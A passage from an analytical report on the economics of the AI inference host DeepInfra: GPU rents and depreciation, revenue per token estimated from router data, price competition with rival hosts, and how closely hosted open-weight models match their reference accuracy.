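The indexes differ much more on rent levels. SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April, and a 28% rise would take that to $4.71. EconoTimes put it at $9.52 in late November. DeepInfra's price of $4.89 is close to the lower figure, so the break-even points at $5.89 in the table above are probably the safer guide.

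DeepInfra has raised its prices too. Spheron's *DeepInfra Pricing 2026* (2026) recorded a B300 price of $4.89 in August, which rose to $5.89 in late November. The price of the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, rose from $0.89 to $1.49 over the same months.

By the end of November there were also signs of a glut. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, that Anthropic was returning chips, and that new curbs on Chinese companies' access could free up more. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" and cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to transfer servers they had committed to rent. But CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), which drew on three price indexes, found only a small one-off dip in on-demand rents.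 It is too early to tell whether rents have stopped rising.

Until then, 2026 had been a good year to own GPUs. Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell while GPU rents rose. A host renewing its lease had to pay more for machines that were producing cheaper tokens. DeepInfra's token prices were under the same pressure, but the cost of the GPUs it already owned did not change.

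However, when DeepInfra uses a GPU to sell tokens, it gives up the rent it could have charged for it. At current prices, a B300 has to bring in more than $5.89 an hour from tokens, or DeepInfra would do better to rent it out. If rents fall far enough, competitors that lease their GPUs can renew at the lower price, while DeepInfra is still paying for chips it bought before the drop.

### How many GPUs the money buys and the traffic needs

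If DeepInfra spent all $107 million on hardware, it could buy about 1,600 B300s, or 200 servers, at $66,000 per GPU. If it set aside a year's running costs, it could buy about 1,500. The first 1,000 GPUs at its Toronto site would cost about $66 million at that price, more than 60% of the round, though DeepInfra hasn't said how it paid for them.

DeepInfra could buy more GPUs if it also borrowed. With a dollar of debt for each dollar of its own, it could buy about 3,200. Two investors in the round, Crescent Cove and Upper90, lend to technology companies as well as buying shares in them, and Upper90 often secures its loans against assets. It isn't clear from the announcements whether either firm lent DeepInfra money, bought shares, or did both.

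The estimates below show how many GPUs five trillion tokens a week would need. They assume that each GPU processes 7,500 tokens per second and that cached input takes no GPU time. *Rent B300*, a page from the GPU marketplace Clore.ai, advertises about that speed on a B300 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. That is a vendor's figure, but it is not far from the 8,517 that SemiAnalysis reported for GLM 5.3 on a B200. The first row uses the mix of DeepInfra's OpenRouter traffic on 27 November.

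| Share of tokens cached | Tokens to process per second | GPUs if always busy | GPUs at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.91 million | 120 | 240 |
| None | 8.27 million | 1,100 | 2,200 |

The true gap between the two cases is smaller than ninefold, because output takes more GPU time per token than input and makes up a larger share of the work when most of the input is cached. Speeds also vary widely between models.

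The size of the catalogue may matter more than either estimate, because each model needs its own GPUs even when few people use it. If DeepInfra kept 40 large models loaded, each on its own eight-GPU server, they would take up 320 GPUs, more than the whole weekly volume would need in the heavily cached case.

Even so, a fleet of a few hundred to about two thousand GPUs could plausibly have served the traffic DeepInfra reported in May. The Series B alone could pay for most of a fleet that size. On the same assumptions, the 16.6 trillion tokens that OpenRouter sent DeepInfra in the week to 27 November would have needed about 400 GPUs at full load or 800 at half load, and DeepInfra could house that many in Toronto alone.

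### How long a GPU keeps its value

The useful life of a GPU affects the cost of owning it more than the interest rate does, at least within the ranges in the table above. It is also the most disputed input. Companies depreciate a machine by spreading its price over the years they expect to use it. A $66,000 GPU costs $22,000 a year over three years and $11,000 a year over six. For a thousand GPUs, choosing the longer life adds $11 million to reported profit in each of the first three years without bringing in any more cash.

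Google and Microsoft have extended the period over which they depreciate hardware from three years to six. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, estimates that such changes will understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion through 2028. *Burry was right about the chips. He didn't know about the software*, a newsletter that supports this view, reports Nvidia's answer that old A100s still run at full utilisation, but objects that a chip can be fully occupied and still be uncompetitive.

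The objection is sound in principle. Suppose a new chip makes tokens cheaper and prices fall to match. A B300 that earns $5.89 an hour today would then earn:

| Tokens on the new chip are | The B300 earns per hour | Result for its owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times cheaper | $3.93 | Covers the full cost in every case above |
| 3 times cheaper | $1.96 | Covers running costs, but not the purchase |
| 10 times cheaper | $0.59 | Barely covers running costs |

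The first row roughly matches Vera Rubin's advantage at ordinary reply speeds, and the second its advantage at high speeds. In the second and third rows, the owner would keep the machine on because it still earns more than it costs to run. Full utilisation therefore doesn't prove Nvidia's argument, because an owner can keep its GPUs busy and still never recover the purchase price.

But rents for one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, even though Blackwell had arrived with tokens nearly ten times cheaper. The reasoning above would have predicted a collapse, which SemiAnalysis says most of the market expected. Some customers renewed H100s at the rate they had signed two or three years before. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, an executive at a neocloud says the company still uses GPUs it has fully written off, and calls predictions of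 a five-year life "completely wrong". The executive has an interest in saying so, but the rents support the claim.

The new chip didn't bring prices down because too few were available to meet demand. Old GPUs hold their value as long as buyers can't get better ones, so the signs of a glut in November matter more to DeepInfra's long-term costs than Rubin's benchmark results.

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by recovering its money quickly. CFi.CN reports that cloud companies earn back the price of a chip in about nine months at current spot rents. The estimates in this report are similar. A B300 rented out constantly at $10.85 an hour would earn back its $66,000 cost in just under nine months, before interest. At DeepInfra's price of $5.89 an hour, it would take nearly 17 months, or about three years if customers used the chip only half the time.

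With DeepCluster, the customer owns the GPUs and bears any loss in their value, while DeepInfra collects a fee for running them.

### Late deliveries and idle machines

An owner also has to order hardware before it knows how much traffic it will have. In its April report on the shortage, SemiAnalysis said that new Blackwell orders would not arrive until June or July, and that customers had already booked all the capacity coming online until August or September. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* gives waits of three to seven months for Nvidia's Blackwell PRO cards, a different product line from the B300. If DeepInfra prepaid for 1,000 B300s and they arrived three months late, the interest at 15% would come to about $2.5 million. It would also lose three months of sales while rents were high.

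Once the machines arrive, DeepInfra has to keep them busy. A B300 that costs $2.72 an hour at full use costs $5.44 per busy hour if it is idle half the time. Full use isn't achievable, since some servers have to be held in reserve. Large cloud operators told SemiAnalysis that they keep 2% to 6% of their servers spare to replace ones that fail.

Demand can also fall quickly. After DeepInfra's router traffic dropped in October, a fleet sized for the peak would have been 37% busy, assuming the same mix of tokens, which is below every break-even point at DeepInfra's own rent. Direct customers, who supplied most of the volume in May, may be steadier.

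Sacra lists this mismatch between GPU purchases and customer use among DeepInfra's main risks, and notes that a host which only resells capacity would avoid it. DeepInfra can rent idle GPUs to other firms. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an older review of GPU clouds by SemiAnalysis, supposed that DeepInfra had started renting out B200s to use idle capacity. But none was available whenever the reviewers tried to rent one, so idle capacity was evidently not a problem at that time. Renting out GPUs would also help least in a glut, when other companies would be trying to rent out their spare machines too.

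### Suppliers among the investors

Two investors in the Series B, Nvidia and Supermicro, sell the kind of hardware that DeepInfra will probably buy with the money. Every GPU on DeepInfra's rental list is made by Nvidia, and DeepInfra says it negotiates with four server makers: Supermicro, Dell, HPE and Lenovo. A third investor, Samsung Next, is part of Samsung, which makes memory chips for GPUs and servers.

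Critics call such deals circular financing. A supplier buys shares in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports a sale that it partly funded. The sale is real, but investors may mistake it for independent demand. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and the customer's future orders.

Nvidia responded to this criticism in a November 2025 memo to analysts, saying that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue and that the companies it invests in earn most of their money from outside customers. The first claim has become harder to accept because, according to CFi.CN, Nvidia has committed to guarantees of up to $118 billion for its cloud customers to keep its sales going. That is slightly more than its revenue in its latest quarter.

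The second part fits DeepInfra well enough, because thousands of developers can buy its tokens and nothing suggests that Nvidia is a large customer. The sums are also small for Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue would rise by less than a thousandth if DeepInfra spent the whole $107 million on Nvidia chips.

The investment could matter more to DeepInfra. In a shortage, a link with Nvidia might help it get chips sooner, although neither company has said that it does. It might also make DeepInfra slower to buy from AMD, even for models that run as cheaply on AMD's chips. DeepInfra's all-Nvidia list could reflect that, or just a preference for running one kind of chip with one set of software.

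Nvidia also holds shares in Fireworks and Baseten, so it gains if any of these hosts grows. Samsung has links with more than one host too. SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure startup Fireworks closes $1.5B round at $17.5B valuation* (2026) lists Samsung Electronics among Fireworks' customers.

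## How much money do the tokens bring in?

A host that owns its GPUs can still lose money if it sells tokens for too little, and DeepInfra has published almost nothing about its revenue from them. Its Series B press release said revenue had tripled since the beginning of 2026 but gave no starting figure, so monthly revenue could have risen from $100,000 to $300,000 or from $10 million to $30 million. DeepInfra seems to have given no dollar figure since. Sacra estimates revenue for several inference companies but not for DeepInfra.

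The claim implies that the company earned about as much per token in May as in January, because by the earlier estimate token volume also roughly tripled over those months. Public prices and router data give a rough idea of how much it earned per token and how far that figure has fallen since.

### From three prices to one

The blended price is the average revenue per million tokens over fresh input, cached input and output together:

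blended price = fresh share × input price + cached share × cached price + output share × output price

The best public example is the October update of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which accounted for 2.27 trillion of DeepInfra's router tokens on 27 November 2026. Vantage estimates that 98.6% of those tokens were input, and that 95.7% of the input came from the cache. The prices below are from DeepInfra's list in late November and include a 51% promotional discount.

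| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Price per million | Adds to the blended price | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 94.4% | $0.0029 | $0.0027 | 25% |
| Fresh input | 4.2% | $0.098 | $0.0042 | 38% |
| Output | 1.4% | $0.294 | $0.0041 | 37% |
| Total | 100% | | $0.0110 | 100% |

At 1.1 cents per million, 2.27 trillion tokens bring in about $25,000. Vantage, which uses prices it observed on the router, gets $24,500.

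DeepInfra advertises a price of 9.8 cents per million input tokens, but it earns about a ninth of that on average because it discounts cached input by 97%. Its discounts on other models are much smaller. Cached input is half price on the older DeepSeek-V3.2, and some models have no discount. For agents, the cached price can therefore matter more than the advertised one.

DeepSeek has led the cuts in cached prices. In April it reduced its charge for cached input to a tenth of the previous level (Gülen, 2026), and DeepInfra followed later. When DeepInfra first listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September, it charged $0.30 for fresh input, $0.06 for cached input and $1.20 for output. With the token mix in the table, the blended price was 8.6 cents per million tokens. By late November the fresh input price had fallen by two-thirds and the cached price by 95%, so the blended price was down 87%.

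Some of the router's customers may pay less than the standard price. Vantage recorded an average output price of $0.235 for the October version, almost exactly 80% of the standard $0.294. DeepInfra charges 80% of its standard price on its Flex tier, which is for requests that can wait. The output prices of two older DeepSeek models also match their Flex rates. But the input price is higher than Flex customers would pay with that much caching, so the match isn't conclusive.

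### Why one day's tokens are worth $411,000 or $51,000

Vantage publishes two totals for what DeepInfra earned through OpenRouter on 27 November. Its ranking of hosts shows $411,300, or $150 million a year at that rate, while its page on DeepInfra shows $51,000, or $18.6 million a year.

Vantage's *Methodology* explains most of the gap. By default, the tracker multiplies each host's list prices by the mix of input and output tokens and ignores cache discounts. A second, cache-adjusted view uses the average prices OpenRouter's customers paid where OpenRouter publishes them, and list prices otherwise.

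The list prices are also too high. For the DeepSeek Flash models, they match DeepInfra's Priority tier, which costs 50% more than the standard one. The October version shows how much each step matters:

| Basis | Blended price per million | Revenue on 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Priority prices, no cache discount | $0.151 | $343,000 |
| Standard prices, no cache discount | $0.101 | $229,000 |
| Standard prices with the cache discount | $0.011 | $25,000 |

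Repeating the first calculation for all nine of DeepInfra's main models gives $411,000, the figure in Vantage's ranking. The $51,000 estimate is far better, so the ranking overstates DeepInfra's router revenue about eightfold.

The lower figure is still approximate. Ideally, Vantage would use each host's own split between input and output tokens, but its method also allows one average for every host of a model. It is probably using the average, because for several models its figures for DeepInfra and DigitalOcean, another cloud company, are identical to a tenth of a percentage point. If 3% of DeepInfra's tokens for the October version were output instead of 1.4%, the blended price would rise by about a third. The estimates also vary from day to day. DeepInfra handled almost the same number of tokens on 26 and 27 November, but Vantage put its earnings at $64,800 on the first day and $51,000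 on the second.

DeepInfra ranks third by tokens but tenth by revenue. OpenAI handled fewer tokens than DeepInfra on the router that day, but its estimated revenue was 16 times as high. The estimates use list prices, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the order of magnitude is plausible given what OpenAI charges for its larger models.

Vantage's page on DigitalOcean gives a more reliable comparison because it uses effective prices. DigitalOcean served 45 billion tokens of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and earned about $21,300. DeepInfra served fifty times as many tokens of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to earn $24,500. Across all models, DigitalOcean earned $45,300 on less than a fifth of DeepInfra's volume. The Kimi model probably costs much more to run, so DigitalOcean's profit per token may be less impressive than its revenue.

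### More tokens, less money for each

DeepInfra's traffic from OpenRouter grew about twentyfold between early July and late November. Its estimated revenue from that traffic didn't quite triple:

| Week (2026) | Tokens | Estimated revenue | Blended price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 July | 0.81 trillion | $120,000 | $0.148 |
| 21–27 November | 16.6 trillion | $345,000 | $0.021 |

On these figures, revenue per token fell by 86%. The true fall may be smaller, because Vantage may have used list prices for the early days, which would overstate July's revenue.

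OpenRouter charges its customers a flat fee of about 5%, so its revenue per token follows the price of the tokens it passes on. That revenue per token also fell, by about 60% from March, as cheap Chinese models took over half of the router's traffic, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. DeepInfra's fall was steeper, which is consistent with its reliance on one heavily discounted model. Its router tokens on 27 November earned an average of 1.9 cents per million, or about 6.2 cents excluding the October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

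### What five trillion tokens a week could earn

DeepInfra's reported volume in May, five trillion tokens a week, comes to 260 trillion a year. Its annual revenue from them depends almost entirely on the blended price:

| Blended price per million | Revenue per year | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $2.6 million | Roughly DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in late November |
| $0.019 | $4.9 million | All of DeepInfra's router traffic on 27 November |
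| $0.05 | $13 million | Illustration |
| $0.07 | $18 million | Fireworks, from its reported totals |
| $0.10 | $26 million | Illustration |
| $0.148 | $38 million | DeepInfra's router traffic in early July |

The last rows are probably more accurate for May than the first two, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash didn't exist yet and DeepInfra's customers were using models that cost more per token.

Investors' valuations also suggest a figure towards the upper end. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts Fireworks' July valuation at about 17.5 times its annualised revenue. At that multiple, the $535 million valuation estimated earlier for DeepInfra, which assumes that investors bought a fifth of the company, implies about $31 million in annual revenue, or 12 cents per million tokens. But the investors may have bought a larger share, or paid a higher multiple because revenue was growing so fast.

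Token counts don't include DeepInfra's income from GPU rentals and its other services. Renting out a hundred B300s all year at the late-November price would bring in $5.2 million, about as much as selling five trillion tokens a week at the router's average price in the last week of November. DeepInfra hasn't said how many B300s it rents out.

Router data also cannot show what direct customers pay. These customers supplied most of DeepInfra's volume in May. They may use larger models, or send less repetitive text that benefits little from caching, and either would raise the blended price. Large customers may also negotiate discounts, which would lower it. Activant Capital warns that OpenRouter's traffic leans towards start-ups and early experiments, and leaves out customised models.

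DeepInfra also resells closed models, including a Claude model listed at $25 per million output tokens. Selling a million of those tokens would bring in as much revenue as selling 2.3 billion tokens of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but DeepInfra presumably has to pass most of it on to Anthropic. If it counts the full price as revenue, its revenue could triple without its profit tripling.

### Fireworks' seven cents

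Fireworks is the only close rival that has published both revenue and volume. In July, Fireworks reported more than $1 billion in annualised revenue and over 40 trillion tokens a day:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ (40,000,000 million tokens × 365) ≈ $0.07 per million tokens

This overstates what Fireworks charges for tokens alone, because the revenue also comes from training customers' models and renting GPUs by the hour. It is still a fair measure of total revenue per token.

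The figure seems to have hardly changed since the previous autumn. Fireworks had about $250 million in annualised revenue in late October 2025 (Renbarger and Weber, 2026, *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*) and was processing just over 10 trillion tokens a day in November (Bordeaux, 2026, *Fireworks AI*). That also works out to about 7 cents per million tokens. Revenue and volume both grew roughly fourfold over the next eight or nine months.

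These are all round numbers, so the close match is partly luck. But if Fireworks had lost most of its revenue per token, as DeepInfra did on the router, it would have reported a very different total by July. Its customised models probably protect it, because customers can't move them to a cheaper host just by changing a setting.

### Several hosts, one model

A router makes it easy to compare what hosts charge for the same model. Morph's *OpenRouter Alternatives and Competitors (2026)* explains that OpenRouter passes on each host's price without a markup and charges 5.5% when customers buy credit. If one host returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next-best one. Sacra warns that a price advantage can disappear "within days" once a competitor matches it.

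The table compares prices for two models. DeepInfra's prices for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash come from its own list. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) gives the dollar prices for DeepSeek's own service, and Merge's price comparison, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, gives Baseten's price for the same model. Morph, which also sells inference, collected the GLM-5.3 prices from each host's price page on 23 November. The last column uses the shop assistant from earlier, with 2,000 tokens of fresh input and 400 of output per exchange.

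| Model | Host | Input per million | Output per million | 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepInfra, October version, 51% off | $0.098 | $0.294 | $0.31 |
| | DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.54 |
| | DeepInfra, full price | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.64 |
| | DeepSeek, peak hours | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.08 |
| | Baseten | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | DeepInfra, 38% off | $0.5625 | $2.50 | $2.13 |
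| | DeepInfra, full price | $0.90 | $4.00 | $3.40 |
| | Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten, Novita | $1.40 | $4.40 | $4.56 |

DeepInfra is the cheapest host for both models, and for the shop it costs less than half as much as Baseten. The gap is wider for agents because Baseten charges $0.03 for cached input, ten times DeepInfra's price. On the November token mix, Baseten's blended price is 5.8 cents per million tokens, compared with DeepInfra's 1.1.

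DeepSeek made the model and also sells access to it, which limits how much DeepInfra can charge. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported off-peak prices of RMB 1 for fresh input, RMB 0.02 for cached input and RMB 4 for output, and double that at peak hours. On the November mix, DeepSeek's own service costs about 1.8 cents off-peak and 3.5 cents at peak. DeepInfra charges the same at all hours and advertises that its promotional price is below DeepSeek's off-peak rate (DeepInfra, 2026).

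DeepInfra's full price is about 2.3 cents. If it ended the promotion and kept all its customers, revenue from this model would double to around $51,000 a day. But DeepInfra would then cost more than DeepSeek for most of the day, and many of the router's customers would probably leave.

DeepInfra doesn't cut its prices this far on every model. Morph lists Kimi K3 at $3.00 for input and $15.00 for output at four other hosts, while DeepInfra charges just 5% less. Those four hosts charge the same amount, so they aren't competing much on price for this model. They may all be following the price set by its developer, and DeepInfra may be choosing a few popular models for deep discounts.

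Hosts of the same older model can differ widely in price and speed. *Best AI Inference Platforms for Speed & Cost in 2026*, a DeepInfra post (Fidanov, 2026), compares hosts of Llama 3.3 70B. For a thousand requests with 800 tokens of input and 300 of output, DeepInfra charged $0.18 and Together AI $1.14. Groq, which makes its own chips, charged $0.71 and delivered 297 tokens per second to each user, compared with 18 from DeepInfra's shared service. Fidanov admits that large batches account for much of DeepInfra's low price. Some of the price difference can last because a slow host and a fast one aren't selling quite the same thing to a customer who needs quick replies.

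But Together AI was slower than Groq in that test and charged more. Customers evidently don't all pick the best offer. Activant Capital found something similar on OpenRouter, where a model's usage depended on its capability and hardly at all on its value for money.

### Does a cent per million cover the cost?

A rough estimate of what a GPU earns from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash starts from the assumption used earlier for DeepInfra's fleet, that a B300 processes 7,500 tokens per second and that cached input takes no GPU time. On the November mix, only 5.6% of the tokens need processing. Then:

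7,500 × 3,600 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 480 million tokens sold per hour

480 × $0.011 ≈ $5.30 per hour

Owning and running a B300 costs about $2.72 an hour at full use, if DeepInfra pays 15% for its capital and the chip lasts five years. The GPU would cover its costs if it were busy a little over half the time. But even at full use, it would earn less than the $5.89 an hour that DeepInfra charges to rent one out.

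The real figure could be much higher, because the assumed speed comes from larger models. In SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.006 to $0.016 per million tokens to run on a rack of GB300s. That model activates 49 billion parameters per token, according to DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one. If cost were proportional to active parameters, the smaller model would cost between a sixth and a third as much to run. Even the highest cost in that range would be less than half the promotional price.

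Those benchmark costs assume that the GPUs are always busy and sit in a kind of rack that DeepInfra may not own, so its real costs are likely to be higher. Even so, DeepInfra is probably not selling the model at a loss. But it may be making less than it could by renting out the same chips. If so, the promotion makes sense mainly as a way to fill idle GPUs or to win customers who later buy something else.

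### Can the margins last?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for an inference company are mostly GPUs. DeepInfra hasn't published its gross margin. Bordeaux puts Fireworks' margin at about 50% as of July 2025, with a target of around 60%. Sacra gives the same figures and notes that subscription software companies typically keep over 70%.

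The Information reported that some inference companies' gross margins had suffered in the past because they rented chips from cloud companies and then rented them out again. Renbarger and Weber also quote a sceptical investor who thought venture capitalists were valuing these companies on revenue and "assuming the margin doesn't matter". The optimists in their article mostly point to growth. Baseten's annualised revenue had reportedly tripled to $600 million, and Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures said the companies' momentum was "hard to deny". Menlo invested in Fireworks' next round, two months later. Fast growth doesn't resolve the concern about margins, since a company can grow quickly by charging too little.

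DeepInfra is less exposed to the problem with rented chips because it owns its chips. Owning also makes gross margin look better, even if nothing else differs. A company that leases a B300 for $2.72 an hour counts the whole amount as a direct cost. An owner normally counts depreciation and running costs, about $1.98, and reports the interest separately. If the chip earns $5.30 an hour, the leasing company has a gross margin of 49% and the owner 63%, though their final profit may be the same. If DeepInfra publishes a margin, it would therefore not be directly comparable with Fireworks'.

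The bigger threat is that the product becomes a commodity, with customers choosing on price because suppliers' versions are much the same. Activant Capital argues that this is happening at every layer of the business. Serving engines are already free. Specialist code for each chip used to give some hosts a large lead, but Nvidia has been catching up. On the H100, an independent program for one of a model's main calculations reached 60% of the chip's theoretical speed, while Nvidia's reached 32%. On Blackwell, the figures were 72% and 55% before Nvidia adopted the same techniques and closed the gap.

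On unmodified models, a host with its own software is now only about 10% better than one using free software, according to people Activant consulted, but it is well ahead on customised models. Activant expects AI that writes chip code to erode the remaining advantage, and gives the independent hosts perhaps 18 to 24 months.

This may hurt Fireworks more than DeepInfra. Fireworks charges extra for software that others may soon match, while DeepInfra already relies on Nvidia's software and sells mostly unmodified models. If every host's software performs equally well, the host with the cheapest hardware can set the lowest price and still make a profit. The danger for DeepInfra is that several rivals have far more money and could lease or buy chips on similar terms.

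Companies that host open-weight models face price pressure from closed labs as well as from other hosts of the same models. In July, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. That is less than Baseten charges for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Selling something other than shared tokens

A host can escape some of this competition by selling services that a router can't compare. DeepInfra already sells private deployments, where a customer runs a model on dedicated GPUs and pays by the hour, including for idle time. Hourly GPU prices have been rising while token prices have fallen. Fidanov listed prices of $2.20 an hour for an H100 and $3.69 for a B200 in August, and by late November both cost about a third more.

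DeepInfra is cheap here too, so it could probably raise its prices further. Morph lists a B200 at $4.89 an hour from DeepInfra, $9.98 from Baseten and $13.00 from Fireworks, though the higher prices may include more software and support.

Long contracts make revenue steadier, but not necessarily large. In the earlier estimate for DeepCluster, where the customer owns the GPUs, at most $0.47 per GPU per hour was left to cover power, space and DeepInfra's fee. At that rate, even the largest cluster, with 5,000 GPUs, would bring in at most about $21 million a year, and much of that would go to the data centre and the electricity supplier. DeepInfra could earn more if it also makes a profit on the hardware.

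Customised models are the most promising alternative, judging by Fireworks' steady revenue per token. Activant argues that a model tuned on one host's system may run worse on another's, and that some hosts may not let the customer move it at all. Baseten, which also specialises in customised models and so has a commercial interest in promoting them, says leading application companies direct 30% to 50% of their model spending to such models. Customisation can also reduce costs. Sacra says Fireworks runs many customers' versions on one shared base model, each with a small file of extra weights called a LoRA adapter, so a version with little traffic doesn't need its own GPUs.

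Even Fireworks doesn't fully control its relationships with customers, because it also sells through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft handles the billing and stores customers' tuned models. Activant thinks Fireworks gave up too much in that deal, because customers who store their models with Microsoft have more reason to stay with Microsoft than with Fireworks.

DeepInfra can host customers' own models and LoRA adapters on private GPUs, but it hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from anything other than shared access to public models.

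## Do customers get the model, the reliability and the privacy they are promised?

DeepInfra sells mostly unmodified public models, so a low price is only worthwhile if the cheap version behaves like the original. Customers never see which copy of the weights a host has loaded or how it runs them. In his post on the Series B, Kanapin promised "more predictable latency", zero data retention, and SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification. Outsiders can test the model and its speed by sending requests, but can verify very little about privacy that way.

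### Why two hosts give different answers

Low precision is the best-known cause. A host that converts 16-bit weights to 4 bits rounds nearly all of them slightly. It can also round the KV cache, which a label giving the weights' precision doesn't cover. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 raised the amount of Kimi K2.6 conversation the company could hold in memory from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million.

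Length limits can do more damage. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and if the host's output limit is too low, the reply is cut off before the answer. When Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts' accuracy in August, the most restrictive hosts of GLM-5.2 scored at most half the reference score on hard science questions. A short context window causes a similar problem with long documents, because the part that doesn't fit never reaches the model.

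Other faults come from the chat template, the code that formats a conversation for the model. For example, earlier tool calls sent to Kimi K2 should have identifiers in one particular format. Moonshot AI, Kimi K2's developer, rewrites any other identifiers before they reach the model. A host that doesn't know about this step can run the right weights and still get tool calls that its software can't read.

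The software that reads those calls matters too. Red Hat (2026) tested old and new versions of two serving programs on a standard tool-calling benchmark. Upgrading both raised the score from 44.8% to 51.4%. Upgrading only one either raised it to 46.0% or lowered it to 43.6%, depending on which, so a host can make a model perform worse by installing an update.

Hosts also make honest mistakes with sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* blames wrong settings for many of the strange benchmark scores users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking.

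### What DeepInfra discloses about precision

DeepInfra discloses the precision of some models. Its guides label its versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 as FP4, or four-bit, and Fidanov notes that its "Turbo" endpoints use eight bits where others use 16.

Artificial Analysis tracks 71 DeepInfra listings, counting some models twice because they can run with or without reasoning. In late November 2026, 12 were labelled as four-bit precision, 23 as eight-bit, and 36 had no precision label. The unlabelled ones included Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and the October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which made up most of DeepInfra's router traffic. A missing label doesn't imply full precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a four-bit (FP4) label with reasoning on and no label with it off, though DeepInfra presumably uses the same weights for both.

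A four-bit label also doesn't show how far a model is from the original. DeepSeek publishes most of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in four bits. Moonshot does the same with Kimi K2.6 but uses a different format, INT4, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. INT4 values are whole numbers, including 5, but FP4 has no 5, so at the same scale a 5 has to become 4 or 6. A host that converts Kimi K2.6's published weights to FP4 therefore rounds them a second time.

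It has a good reason to do so, because a token in FP4 costs about a third as much as one in INT4. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B200 · Precision Comparison*, a B200 produces 1,057 tokens per second in FP4 and 344 in INT4, at 55 tokens per second per user.

### How close the models come to the originals

Differences between hosts have been publicly known since at least August 2025, when *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discussed an Artificial Analysis test of gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis now publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index, for which it runs the official weights on its own GPUs, gives each host the same questions, and reports the host's score as a percentage of the score from its own run.

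Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three tests with equal weight:

| Test | Questions or tasks | Repeats | Attempts per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Hard academic questions | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Reasoning over long documents | 25 | 25 | 625 |

Five of DeepInfra's listings had a score in a snapshot from 23 November:

| Model | Accuracy against reference | Minutes per task | Seconds to first answer | Failed requests |
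|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 101% | 23.8 | 86 | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October version | 101% | 18.1 | 53 | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 81.9 | 82 | 27.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 96% | 22.1 | 71 | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96% | 16.8 | 39 | 0.0% |

These are good results. A score of 101% means that DeepInfra's copy did slightly better than the reference, probably by chance. The 25 GLM-5.3 endpoints with a score had a median of 97%, and three scored below 80%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. None reached 100%, so the reference run may have scored a little high by chance, which would lower every host's percentage. DeepInfra scored 98% on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 81% for Together AI and 78% for Google's Vertex service, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

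However, none of the 35 listings labeled four-bit or eight-bit had a score, so the index can't confirm DeepInfra's claim that its NVFP4 conversions lose no meaningful accuracy.

An average can also hide a serious fault. In August, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, which is 59% of the reference score of 37%. If such a host matched the reference on the other two tests, it would still average 86% of the reference across all three. Developers building agents should therefore check the tool-calling score separately.

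### Moonshot's test of tool calls

Moonshot built its own check after users complained about Kimi K2 on other hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and measures two things. The first is whether the model decides to call a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own API. The second is schema accuracy:

schema accuracy = tool calls in the correct format ÷ all tool calls

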